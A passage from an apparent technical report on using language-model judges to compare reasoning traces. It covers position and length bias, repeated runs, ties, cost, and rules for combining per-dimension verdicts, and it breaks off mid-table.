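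Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into traces, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, without changing the answer or the argument for it. In this test, 44.8% of the answers were correct. When the sentences came at the start of the trace, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%. Making all four sentences false lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate from 61.0% to 47.6% but raised GPT-4o's from 18.4% to 23.4%. So the judges reacted to the interruption itself, and whether the inserted text was true had a less consistent effect.

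The position of the true sentences mattered too. When they came at the end of the trace, GPT-4o still accepted 39.2% of answers. In the logarithm example, the serious error in trace B comes near the beginning and the harmless one in trace A comes at the end. A judge influenced by position would prefer trace A partly for the wrong reason, and it might be too lenient if the positions were reversed.

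Tu and colleagues' judges evaluated answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues' judge compares traces whose answers are both correct. This changes what the results mean in two ways. First, if reasoning makes a judge more lenient in general, the effect should largely cancel when both traces contain reasoning, and only a difference in fluency would favour one of them. Second, rejecting a correct answer because its reasoning is flawed is an error in Tu and colleagues' task, but a judge comparing traces should detect such flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have rejected some correct answers for this reason.

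The judges also gave their verdicts without reasoning first, to save compute. Judges that write out an analysis might be less swayed by fluent text. The results are therefore a reason to test whether fluent text sways full-trace judges, especially small ones, but they don't show that the condensed view is better. The main path has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it is also the model's own fluent text.

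### Judged and actual importance of steps

Some facts about a trace may not be visible in any view. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked whether a judge can tell which steps affected the model's answer. They measured each step's effect by resampling:

1. Cut the trace just before the step, have the model continue from there 50 times, and record how often it reaches the original answer. Call this share V.
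2. Do the same from just after the step, and call the share Q.
3. The step's advantage is A = Q − V.

If the model reaches its answer in 26 of 50 continuations before a step and 47 of 50 after it, the step's advantage is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. With only 50 continuations, small differences are mostly noise, so Du and colleagues pooled neighbouring steps with similar values and looked for lasting jumps. They called a step consequential if its advantage was very likely above 0.1 or below −0.1.

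The figures in the example match a real step. While solving a geometry problem, a model writes that it may have made an error "in the problem setup" and that it will check again, which has no effect on its chance of reaching the answer. Later it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. It finds a wrong sign there, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues slightly overstate the similarity when they describe the two steps as indistinguishable from the text, since only the second names a specific place where the error might be. But a reader couldn't know from that sentence alone that the suspicion was right.

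Du and colleagues then had judges rate the advantage of steps in mathematics solutions by a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Each judge saw the question, the target answer, the full response and the step to rate. Only 1.8% of the steps were consequential, so they scored the judges on how well their ratings picked out these rare steps. On this scale, random ratings score about 0.02. Because the measurements are noisy, the realistic ceiling even for a perfect judge was about 0.6 rather than 1.

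The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065. Training models on the measured values helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, with scores of 0.28 to 0.30. When the answer was correct, the trained models scored only 0.065 to 0.10, against a ceiling of 0.51 to 0.64. These lower scores are the relevant ones for Zhang and colleagues, who compare only traces with correct answers. Condensing didn't cause the low scores, because the judges saw the full response. No judge had more than 32 billion parameters. A larger one might do better, though size made little difference among the trained models.

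A judge can still assess the quality of a step. A step can be necessary to an argument yet have an advantage of zero if the model would have made an equivalent step anyway. Du and colleagues give the example of evaluating a logical expression. A capable model reaches the right value from any point, so no single step changes its chances of success, although the argument would fail without the subexpressions. Micro-effectiveness concerns whether steps are valid, and a judge can check that by reading them.

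The result matters more for efficiency. Zhang and colleagues' macro-efficiency prompt tells the judge to accept checks only when they "shorten or stabilise the plan", which depends on what would have happened without them. A judge can see that a check repeats an earlier one or uses an independent method, but it has little basis for deciding whether the check made the answer more likely. A confident explanation of how the check stabilised the reasoning may be no better than a guess. Prompts should therefore tell the judge to assess features of the text, such as whether the trace contains an unresolved doubt and whether the check addresses it.

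A developer can measure a check's effect by sampling continuations of the trace from before and after it. In the derivative example, fifty continuations from just before the two later checks and fifty from just after would test whether the checks stabilised the reasoning. If nearly all of both sets ended in the correct derivative, the checks made no difference to the outcome, although they might still reassure a reader. Testing one stretch of one trace this way takes 100 continuations, which is practical for auditing a sample of verdicts but too much compute for labelling 100,000 pairs.

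### Matching the view to the dimension

Outlines, with small additions, work well for the macro dimensions. Main paths are harder to justify for the micro dimensions, because padding and errors can occur in any step, including those the main path omits. If the judge is strong and both traces fit comfortably in the prompt, the full text with its branches marked is better for the micro dimensions. If the judge is weaker, or the traces are too long for it to read reliably, the main path is a sensible compromise. No published experiment has tested these pairings of input and dimension.

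| Dimension | View | Evidence it shows | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-efficiency | Outline with token counts | Restarts, repeated branches and their cost | A summary makes a useless step sound useful |
| Macro-effectiveness | Outline, plus the original text of unclear nodes | How the parts of the argument connect | A summary hides a gap or creates a contradiction |
| Micro-efficiency | Full trace with branches marked | Padding and repetition in every step | The judge counts an abandoned branch again as macro-level waste |
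| Micro-effectiveness | Full trace with branches marked | Errors in every step, and whether the answer depends on them | Fluent text persuades the judge, or length hides an error |

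## Running the comparisons: order, repeats and ties

A judge with position bias favors the trace in one place in the prompt, regardless of its content. A single comparison can't distinguish this bias from a preference for the better trace. Zhang and colleagues therefore judge each pair in both orders, several times, and keep a label only if the verdicts consistently favor one trace.

### How much the order matters

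*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) measured how often judges kept their verdict when the two responses were swapped, and found that most judges favoured the first response. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 12 judges and 22 tasks. They separately measured whether a judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt, whether it keeps the verdict after a swap, and whether its inconsistent verdicts favour one position. In the 2025 published version, they report that position bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the two texts and only weakly on their length. Position bias should therefore be more of a problem for traces of similar quality than for long traces.

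*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurements, from tests of 21 judges in March and April 2026. It defines position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first response wins. On MT-Bench, this was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek-V3.2, the judge Zhang and colleagues used, had the third-highest figure, 9.4 points. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so a judge that writes out its reasons first may do better.

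Ties can distort this measure. A judge that calls a tie in 10% of comparisons and splits the rest evenly picks the first response 45% of the time, which looks like a five-point bias. The flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two responses are swapped, is easier to interpret. Among 16 of the judges, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct.

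Flip rates are much higher when the texts are close. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of the same news article, all cut to about the same length. When the judges had to name a winner, they picked the same position in both orders on 24% to 53% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1, the predecessor of Zhang and colleagues' judge, had the highest rate. With the article at the top of the prompt, it chose whichever summary came first on 52.3% of pairs and whichever came second on 1.0%. With the article at the bottom, it chose whichever came second on 25.5% and whichever came first on 7.2%.

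In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Zhang and colleagues' prompts put the problem directly before Trace 1, so the same pattern would favour Trace 1. The effect may be weaker with these prompts, because a mathematics problem is much shorter than an article.

Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on pairs of identical responses, with ties allowed. The share of verdicts for the first response minus the share for the second was at most 0.04, and he calls position bias negligible. But the judges only had to notice that the two texts were the same. Small judges can do very badly on ordinary pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76.2% for an 8-billion-parameter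 Llama 3 model, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each verdict.

### The protocol

Zhang and colleagues give two different numbers of evaluations per pair of traces. The appendix on the dataset gives three per order, or six in all. The cost estimate gives "four orderings", which presumably means four evaluations, since two traces have only two orders. The token count fits four better, since six would leave under 1,200 tokens per evaluation for the instructions, both condensed traces and the reasons.

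They also don't say whether "consistent" means that all the runs agree or only that most do. This matters because a majority rule produces far more accidental winners.

A simpler protocol calls the judge once in each order and counts any disagreement between the two verdicts as a tie. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses it to compare question-answering systems. Soumik found that this protocol raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench by 4.7 points. Adding a rubric and step-by-step reasoning increased the gain to 7.5 points, and the same combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points. The human labels include ties, so some of the gain may come from the judge declaring more ties.

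### How often a judge agrees with itself by chance

Suppose two traces are equally good, the judge picks whichever comes first with probability 0.7, and a label counts only if all six calls agree. The 0.7 is plausible for a close pair, since DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in 75.6% of its verdicts when the article was at the top.

To win every call, a given trace has to win three times from first place and three times from second. If the calls are independent, the probability of this is 0.7³ × 0.3³, or about 0.9%. Either trace could do this, so the judge produces a false winner on about 1.9% of even pairs.

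| Calls on an even pair | Calculation | False winners |
|---|---|---|
| Six, all in one order | 0.7⁶ + 0.3⁶ | 11.8% |
| Two in each order | 2 × 0.7² × 0.3² | 8.8% |
| Three in each order | 2 × 0.7³ × 0.3³ | 1.9% |
| Three in each order, but repeats copy the first call | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 | 42% |

When the judge sees each pair in both orders, position bias makes false winners rarer, because it pulls the judge towards a different trace in each order. A judge with no position bias that guessed on every call would pick a false winner in 3.1% of evenly matched pairs.

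The last row shows how much the rate of false winners depends on whether the repeats are independent. Repeats are exact copies if the model provider stores replies and returns them for identical prompts, which is why Norman and colleagues turned this caching off. Without caching, verdicts vary a little even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two judges from different model families sometimes changed their verdicts between identical calls at that setting. But Norman and colleagues' judges had an average test-retest reliability of 0.943 (1 means perfect agreement between runs) on MT-Bench. At temperature 0, the rate of false winners is therefore probably closer to 42% than to 1.9%. A higher temperature makes the repeats more informative because an undecided judge is more likely to give different verdicts.

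Agreement between repeats is weak evidence that a judge is right. Qwen3-8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 but also the strongest position bias of all 21 judges.

Swapping the order also doesn't correct a bias towards a property of the trace itself, such as its length. If the judge picks the longer of two equally good traces with probability 0.9, that trace wins all six calls 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time, while the shorter one does so about once in a million pairs. The shorter trace gets 10% of the individual verdicts but almost none of the labels that remain after filtering, so requiring agreement amplifies any steady bias. The figures are the same if the judge prefers shorter traces, which is more likely when two of the four prompts reward efficiency.

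If the rule is that all calls must agree, a developer can save money by making one call in each order and stopping if they disagree. In the example, this would settle 58% of even pairs after two calls without changing any label. Running all six calls on a sample of pairs is still useful because the pattern of verdicts shows why the calls disagree. If the trace shown first wins all three calls in each order, the cause is position bias. Two-to-one splits suggest that the judge has no consistent preference.

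### Length and formatting

Estimates of length bias differ widely, mainly because researchers measure it differently. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two responses with the verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they conclude that length bias is no longer a priority under standard pairwise prompts, although they tested only one such prompt. Soumik, who used five of the same judges, compared responses with versions about 2.8 times as long and considered a tie the right verdict. He also compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, with headings, lists and bold type.

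| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for longer version (Soumik) | Preference for markdown (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Soumik's scores are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other. Three judges whose verdicts had almost no correlation with length in the first test clearly preferred longer text in the second. Some of the longer versions may have been more useful, and there were only 50 pairs of each kind, but a low correlation over ordinary pairs doesn't prove that a judge ignores length. The preference for markdown is more likely to be a bias than the preference for length. On 30 of the pairs, two people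 chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

The opposite mistake is to treat every link between length and verdict as bias. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs before they equalised the lengths and 57% afterwards. Some of the longer summaries may have won because they contained more of the important facts. For reasoning traces, *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found that longer ones were less often correct, with a correlation of −0.252 for one small model, largely because models write more when they have difficulty with a problem. The correlation fell to about zero in pairs of traces that followed the same plan and differed only in how much detail they gave.

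Pairs like these are the best way to test a judge of traces, because the right verdict is known in advance. The padding test described earlier is one example, and a developer can make several others from a few hundred sound traces:

| Original trace compared with | Right verdict on efficiency | Right verdict on effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A copy padded with repeated sentences | Original | Tie |
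| A paraphrase of the same length | Tie | Tie |
| A copy with headings and bold type | Tie | Tie |
| A copy with added phrases such as "wait, let me think" | Original | Tie |
| A copy without a step that the argument needs | Not tested | Original |

The fourth test matters more for traces than for ordinary responses because models constantly write phrases like these in their traces. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that such phrases, which imitate reflection, significantly changed the verdicts of judges that reason before answering. The last test catches a judge that just picks the shorter text. Soumik ran a similar check with truncated responses, and his judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases.

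For ordinary pairs, a developer can compare the effectiveness verdicts on all pairs with those on pairs whose traces are nearly equal in length. If one model's traces win often overall but not among the length-matched pairs, the judge may be deciding by length. Matching lengths would be wrong for efficiency verdicts, because it would also remove real differences in wasted work.

The wording of the judging prompt can be tested in the same way. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) use several paraphrases of each comparison prompt and discard those that produce too many contradictory verdicts. Paraphrases are also more useful than repeats, because running the same prompt many times may not reveal that a verdict depends on one phrase in the instructions.

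### Cues the judge doesn't mention

The judge's written reasons may not reveal a bias. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added to the judge's prompt a sentence about each response, such as that it dated from 1950 or 2025, or that its author was an expert. They then swapped these labels between the two responses and left everything else the same.

On 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the second was labelled 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped, a shift of 30 points. The shift for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 16 points. Labelling one answer as from an expert and the other as from an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. Some other effects were only three to five points, too small to be reliable with 100 pairs.

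Neither judge mentioned the labels in its reasons, and both instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. This may be partly because the output format put the choice before the reason. Even when the reasons come first, reading them is no substitute for changing one feature of the input and checking whether the verdict changes.

Cues like these can slip into trace comparisons by accident, such as in model names, file names or markers that only one family of models uses. Developers should remove them before the judge sees the traces. They can then add a label on purpose, such as "from a larger model", and move it from one trace to the other to see how easily it sways the judge.

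### What happens to the ties

About 20% of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons produced no label, and these were presumably the hard cases. Removing them is reasonable for training, since a wrong label can do more harm than a missing one. They also train their reward model with the Bradley–Terry method, which requires a winner in every pair.

Leaving out ties is less reasonable for testing. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of the pairs when 80% are retained, and can only guess on the rest. If each guess earns half credit, its score over all the pairs is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. Comparisons between models change even more. If one model's traces win 30 comparisons out of 100, the other's win 10, and 60 are ties, the first model has a win rate of 75% without ties and 60% if each tie counts as half a win. Zhang and colleagues leave ties out of their win rates between trained models, so those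 figures show which model is ahead but can overstate the difference.

As with the 232 ties on full traces, the total number of discarded pairs doesn't show how many were really even and how many had unstable verdicts. Zarei and colleagues separate these cases by sorting pairs by their verdicts in the two orders. The shares below are for GPT-5-mini with the article at the bottom, when it judged one criterion at a time, analysed both summaries first and was allowed to call them equal.

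| Verdicts in the two orders | What it suggests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same summary wins twice | A stable preference | 13.2% |
| Tie twice | No difference the judge can detect | 59.0% |
| A win and a tie | A borderline case | 20.0% |
| The same place wins twice | Position decided the verdict | 7.8% |

The two orders disagree on 27.8% of pairs, the sum of the last two rows. This total can mislead on its own because most of the agreement consists of ties. Where the judge named a winner in both orders, it chose the same position both times in 7.8 / (7.8 + 13.2), or about 37%, of cases. Zarei and colleagues recommend reporting three figures together: the total disagreement, the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders, and, among pairs with a winner named in both orders, the share where the judge chose the same position. For traces, developers should report these figures separately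 for each dimension, because ties are probably much more common on some dimensions than on others. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the median disagreement ranged from 4.0% on fluency to 42.7% on informativeness.

Separating stable ties from position-driven verdicts is useful because they occur on different kinds of pairs. Pairs of summaries that tied in both orders were noticeably more alike than pairs with the same winner in both orders, while pairs whose verdict depended on position were hardly more alike than those with a stable winner. Counting both as ties would treat the judge's position bias as similarity between the texts.

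Allowing ties doesn't by itself make a judge more consistent. When Zarei and colleagues added a tie option to a plain question about overall quality, verdicts differed between the two orders more often in six of eight settings, often because the judge called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. When the judge assessed each criterion separately, allowing ties and requiring a written analysis of both summaries cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with doing neither. This supports Zhang and colleagues' approach of judging each dimension separately, giving reasons before the verdict and allowing ties, although Zarei and colleagues didn't check the verdicts against human judgements.

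Stable ties can also be used in training. The Davidson model, which Huang and colleagues use for ranking, extends Bradley–Terry by giving ties their own probability. If two traces have scores s and t, with a = eˢ and b = eᵗ, then

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab)),

where ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 0.5, two traces with equal scores tie 20% of the time, and two traces whose scores differ by 3 tie about 10% of the time. A reward model trained this way would learn from a tie that the two scores should be close. Pairs with unstable verdicts should still be left out, since they show only that the judge couldn't decide.

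### Cost

Zhang and colleagues estimate that their dataset cost about $5,000, or $0.05 per retained pair. The whole procedure used under 12 billion tokens. Building the step graphs took about 30 calls per trace and used more tokens than the comparisons did. The estimate covers only DeepSeek-V3.2's tokens, so it excludes the cost of generating the traces with the seven other models.

Repeats are a fairly small part of the cost. Going from four runs to six would increase the comparison tokens by half, adding about 1.8 billion, or roughly $750 if all tokens cost the same. For the evenly matched pair in the example, the extra runs would cut the rate of false winners from 8.8% to 1.9% if the calls were independent. If the repeats mostly reproduced earlier verdicts, the money would be better spent on paraphrased prompts or a second judge.

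## Combining the dimension verdicts into one preference

A trace can win on efficiency and lose on effectiveness. To combine those verdicts into one preference, a developer has to decide how much wasted work outweighs a flaw in the argument or, as Zhang and colleagues do, leave that decision to the judge.

### The fifth prompt

After the four dimension prompts, a fifth prompt gives the judge the problem, both original traces in full, and the four verdicts with their reasons. The prompt restates what to reward and penalise on each dimension, then asks for an overall winner or a tie. The judge must name a decisive strength and a notable weakness of each trace, and resolve any trade-offs between efficiency and effectiveness and between the macro and micro levels.

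The judge therefore bases its overall preference on a fresh reading of the full text rather than a tally of the four verdicts. The prompt describes these verdicts as "structured supporting signals". If they conflict with the judge's own reading, the judge should explain the discrepancy and "determine which dimensions dominate the final preference". It may choose a trace that lost on three of the four dimensions, as long as it explains why.

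This has two advantages over counting. The judge can account for how serious a fault is, which a bare verdict doesn't show. It can also detect errors that condensing removed, such as the false cancelling in the logarithm example, which probably never reaches the micro-effectiveness judge.

The prompt's main weakness is that it requires the judge to resolve trade-offs without setting priorities, so the judge can put efficiency first in one pair and effectiveness first in the next. Its definitions also differ slightly from the earlier ones. For example, the micro-effectiveness prompt penalises redundant statements, but the fifth prompt's summary of that dimension doesn't mention them. The judge may then overrule a verdict only because the standard has changed.

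Zhang and colleagues don't compare the fifth prompt with a simple vote. They also don't report how often the judge departs from the majority or which dimensions dominate. Their one ablation concerns a later stage, the weight of the reward model's score in training. A developer could fill this gap by running the fifth prompt in four versions on the same few hundred pairs:

- with the traces but no verdicts
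- with the verdicts and reasons but no traces
- with both, as published
- with both, but with "Trace 1" and "Trace 2" exchanged throughout the verdicts and reasons

If the first version gives nearly the same preferences as the third, the four dimension verdicts add little. If the preference usually flips in the last version, the judge is mostly copying the verdicts, and a fixed rule would do the same job without a model call.

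### Fixed rules and a case that separates them

In a new example, trace A is compact, but the model changes its approach halfway through without giving a reason. In trace B, the model explains each change but keeps repeating its checks. Neither trace contains a false step. The judge prefers A on macro-efficiency and micro-efficiency, prefers B on macro-effectiveness, and calls a tie on micro-effectiveness.

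| Rule | How it decides | Result | Patterns without a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | The trace with more dimension wins | A, 2 to 1 | 19 of 81 |
| Weighted sum | The same, but effectiveness wins count double | Tie, 2 to 2 | 13 of 81 |
| Effectiveness first | More effectiveness wins; efficiency only breaks ties | B | 9 of 81 |
| Unanimity | At least one win and no losses | No preference | 51 of 81 |

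Four dimensions with three outcomes each give 3⁴ = 81 possible verdict patterns. The last column counts the patterns for which the rule produces no winner.

The rules contradict one another less often than this case suggests. The majority and effectiveness-first rules pick opposite winners in only four of the 81 patterns. In each, one trace wins both efficiency dimensions while the other wins one effectiveness dimension and ties the other. The patterns aren't equally common in practice, and the choice of rule matters less the more the dimensions agree.

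The exact weights matter even less. Suppose each efficiency win counts 1 and each effectiveness win counts w. Every w between 1 and 2 gives the same result on every pattern, so 1.3 and 1.7 are interchangeable. Any w above 2 gives the same results as the effectiveness-first rule, because two efficiency wins can then never outweigh one effectiveness win.

### When to use each rule

Majority vote is the easiest rule to explain and needs no weights. It suits exploratory comparisons where a developer has no reason to value one dimension over another. But it counts a slightly wordy step and a circular argument as equal losses, so a trace with small advantages on two dimensions can win despite a serious gap on a third.

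A weighted sum suits a developer who cares more about effectiveness but would give up a little of it for a large gain in efficiency. With four verdicts, the useful weights for effectiveness are exactly 2, which leaves cases like this one tied, or anything between 1 and 2, which means A wins this case but one effectiveness win still counts for more than one efficiency win.

Putting effectiveness first is the safest choice when the preferences will train a model to reason in a trustworthy way, because a trace can't make up for a worse argument by being shorter. Efficiency still decides between equally sound arguments, but only if the judge calls ties on effectiveness. If it invents a small difference in every pair, the efficiency verdicts almost never count.

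The rule also depends heavily on its first stage. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found a similar problem when judges used a tree of criteria to find faults in a response. The judges first chose the branches that looked faulty and then checked only the criteria in those branches. If they missed a faulty branch, they never checked the criteria below it. On responses with faults in several branches, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of fully correct diagnoses was 16.4% with this method and 23.9% when it checked every criterion separately. Similarly, a wrong effectiveness verdict can make two correct efficiency verdicts irrelevant.

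Unanimity is useful for training data when pairs are plentiful and wrong labels do serious harm. It keeps only pairs where no dimension favours the loser, so most of the pairs it removes involve a trade-off. A reward model trained on the rest would learn little about how to resolve trade-offs. Unanimity can also discard most of the data. It would have kept at most 17 of Xiong and colleagues' 126 reasoning pairs, though ordinary data contains fewer conflicts than their set.

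None of these rules accounts for whether an unexplained change of approach in trace A is a minor flaw or leaves a hole in the argument. A rule could do so if the judge also rated each difference as slight or serious. A compromise that uses fewer tokens is to use unanimity where it gives a winner and run the fifth prompt only where dimensions conflict. If the fifth prompt runs once per evaluation and a full trace averages 1,500 tokens, the full traces in it make up more than 40% of the tokens in Zhang and colleagues' comparison stage, so the saving could be considerable. But the judge would no longer reread the full traces when the dimensions agree, so it could miss an error that condensing had removed.

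### Weights fitted to human choices

Instead of choosing weights, a developer can estimate them from pairs on which people have stated an overall preference. Let v be 1 for a dimension that A wins, −1 for one that B wins and 0 for a tie. A logistic regression then finds the four weights that best predict the human choices:

P(people prefer A) = σ(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

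The formula has no constant term, so swapping the two traces swaps their probabilities. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.5 for macro-efficiency, 1.2 for macro-effectiveness, 0.4 for micro-efficiency and 1.5 for micro-effectiveness. The sum for the example is 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.4 = −0.3, which gives A a 43% chance of being the human choice. A developer could treat a probability this close to 50% as a tie.

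Fitting weights is worth the effort when the goal is to match the preferences of a particular group of readers, such as mathematics teachers. People should label mainly pairs where the dimensions disagree, since a pair that A wins on all four provides almost no information about the dimensions' relative importance. The developer should then test the weights on pairs not used to fit them. If two dimensions nearly always agree, their separate weights will be unreliable even when the weights predict preferences well.

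Fitting the same regression to the judge's overall preferences from the fifth prompt, instead of to human preferences, can show which dimensions influence the judge most on average.

*Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) warns that scores from language models tend to bunch in the middle of the scale, which makes regression weights less reliable. Verdicts avoid this problem because they have only three values. The paper bases its weights on how well each criterion discriminates, using the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which compares criteria in pairs. This doesn't require people to choose which trace is better overall, but a criterion that discriminates well isn't necessarily important. For example, wordiness may separate traces more clearly than validity does but matter less.

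### Uncertain verdicts and repeated runs

A verdict that the judge repeats every time should arguably count for more than one it reaches only narrowly. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) makes this point about rubrics that weight all criteria equally, where an uncertain judgement counts as much as a confident one.

A simple correction is to run the judge several times and average each dimension's verdicts before adding them up, counting a preference for A as +1 and for B as −1. For example, if the judge compares A and B six times, three in each order, it might prefer B on macro-effectiveness every time, which averages −1. On each of the two efficiency dimensions, it might prefer A four times and B twice, which averages (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. The sum is 0.33 + 0.33 − 1 = −0.33, so B wins, whereas a majority vote using the most frequent verdict on each dimension would choose A. Averaging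 does not reduce a bias that affects every run in the same way.

The result also depends on whether a developer combines the dimensions before or after comparing the two orders. Suppose the judge always prefers A on macro-efficiency, but on the other three dimensions it picks whichever trace comes first. If the developer takes a majority in each order separately, A wins 4 to 0 when it comes first and loses 3 to 1 when it comes second, so the pair has no consistent winner. If the developer first turns the three unstable verdicts into ties, A wins on the one stable dimension. Comparing the orders within each dimension first keeps more information, but it can produce a winner from a single verdict. For training data, requiring at least two stable dimensions would be sensible.

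### One fault, several votes

In the logarithm example, Zhang and colleagues count the false cancellation against the trace on all four dimensions. Under a majority rule, that one mistake becomes a 4–0 loss. Under a unanimity rule, the pair looks like a particularly clear case, although the four votes are hardly independent.

The same thing may be happening with A and B. If B loses both efficiency dimensions because of the same repeated check, the 2–1 majority counts that fault twice against a single fault in A. Combining the two efficiency verdicts into one, and the two effectiveness verdicts into another, would give a tie.

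A standard formula shows how much correlation reduces the value of extra votes. If k verdicts have an average correlation of r with one another, their average is about as precise as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent verdicts. For four verdicts, this is 2.3 when r is 0.25, 1.6 when r is 0.5, and 1.1 when r is 0.9. The correlations of 0.90 or more that Pathak and colleagues found between some criteria would make four votes worth little more than one, although their judge scored all criteria in a single prompt.

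Correlation between dimension verdicts doesn't alone prove double counting, since a trace with several separate merits deserves credit for each. Double counting occurs only when several verdicts refer to the same fault.

Statistical corrections can't distinguish between these situations. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes one called RRD, which lowers the weights of criteria whose results correlate on a sample of responses. This reduces double counting but doesn't account for how important each criterion is. For instance, if the two effectiveness dimensions correlated most strongly, RRD would reduce their influence even when the developer cares mainly about effectiveness.

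It is better to prevent double counting in the prompts, for example by removing redundancy from the micro-effectiveness criteria. The fifth prompt could also help, because the judge is given the reasons and can check whether two of them cite the same step, but the prompt doesn't currently tell it to. A possible addition is "If several judgements cite the same fault, count it once, under the dimension it affects most." Putting effectiveness first also limits the damage, since a fault that makes a trace lose on both efficiency dimensions still can't outweigh the other trace's loss on effectiveness.

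### Does a model combine verdicts better than a rule?

In *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*, Saha, Levy and colleagues (2023) had a model choose up to five criteria for a question, score two responses from 1 to 5 on each criterion separately, and merge the results. They built two versions of the merge step. One adds up the scores, and the other gives the scores and explanations to a model, which decides how to combine them. They don't compare the two versions in the paper, and they report all their results with the sum, which they found is "simple and works well in practice".

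Their results do show how far a simple sum can go. With Llama-2-70B-chat as the judge, on 300 pairs of responses to writing questions from MT-Bench, they found:

| Method | Agreement with people | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 0.43 | 51.7% |
| Several criteria, all in one call | 0.43 | 43.0% |
| Majority of repeated overall verdicts | 0.52 | 35.7% |
| Separate criteria, scores added up | 0.55 | 17.3% |

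Most of the gain in agreement came from combining several votes. Repeating the same overall question raised agreement from 0.43 to 0.52. Using separate criteria added only 0.03 more, but it halved the share of verdicts that depended on the order in which the pair was shown. For GPT-4, a much stronger judge, the total gain over a single overall verdict was just 0.03, and dependence on order hardly changed. Current judges may therefore benefit less from combining verdicts.

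Adding scores has an advantage over counting verdicts, because a large difference on one dimension can outweigh small differences on others. But *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge's scores may differ by more on some dimensions than on others, even when it judges all of them correctly. If sound and unsound traces typically differ by half a point on effectiveness, and concise and padded traces by two points on efficiency, an equally weighted sum gives efficiency four times the influence. Counting verdicts avoids this problem because every win counts the same, though a dimension that usually ties will decide few pairs.

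Qian and colleagues tested fixed rules more cleanly, keeping the criteria and the judge's verdicts the same and changing only the rule for combining the verdicts. They used 1,500 examples from two sets with criteria written by experts. The simplest rule was a sum weighted by importance. The alternatives combined related criteria in groups first, applied RRD's correction for correlation, or did both.

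| Rule | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama-3.1, 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Groups first | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Weighted sum with correction | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Groups first with correction | 72.5% | 71.3% |

The figures show how often each judge picked the better response. No alternative improved on the simple sum for both judges, and the largest change was 1.7 points. With 1,500 examples, differences of this size may be partly chance. This is some evidence that elaborate rules aren't worth using, but it doesn't cover having a model merge the verdicts. It also comes from rubrics that judge open-ended responses rather than reasoning traces. The choice of rule may matter more with only four verdicts, because a single verdict can then change the winner.

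For now, the sensible default is a fixed rule that the developer chooses in advance and states openly. The fifth prompt should replace it only if it matches human overall choices better on pairs where the dimensions conflict. Either way, the developer should store the four verdicts with the preference, because nobody can recover them from the preference alone.

### How consistent verdicts can form a cycle

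With only two traces, a rule at worst picks the wrong one. With three or more, its preferences can contradict one another even if every dimension verdict is correct. Suppose the judge ranks traces A, B and C (again new ones) as follows, with all three tied on micro-efficiency:

| Dimension | Ranking | A against B | B against C | C against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
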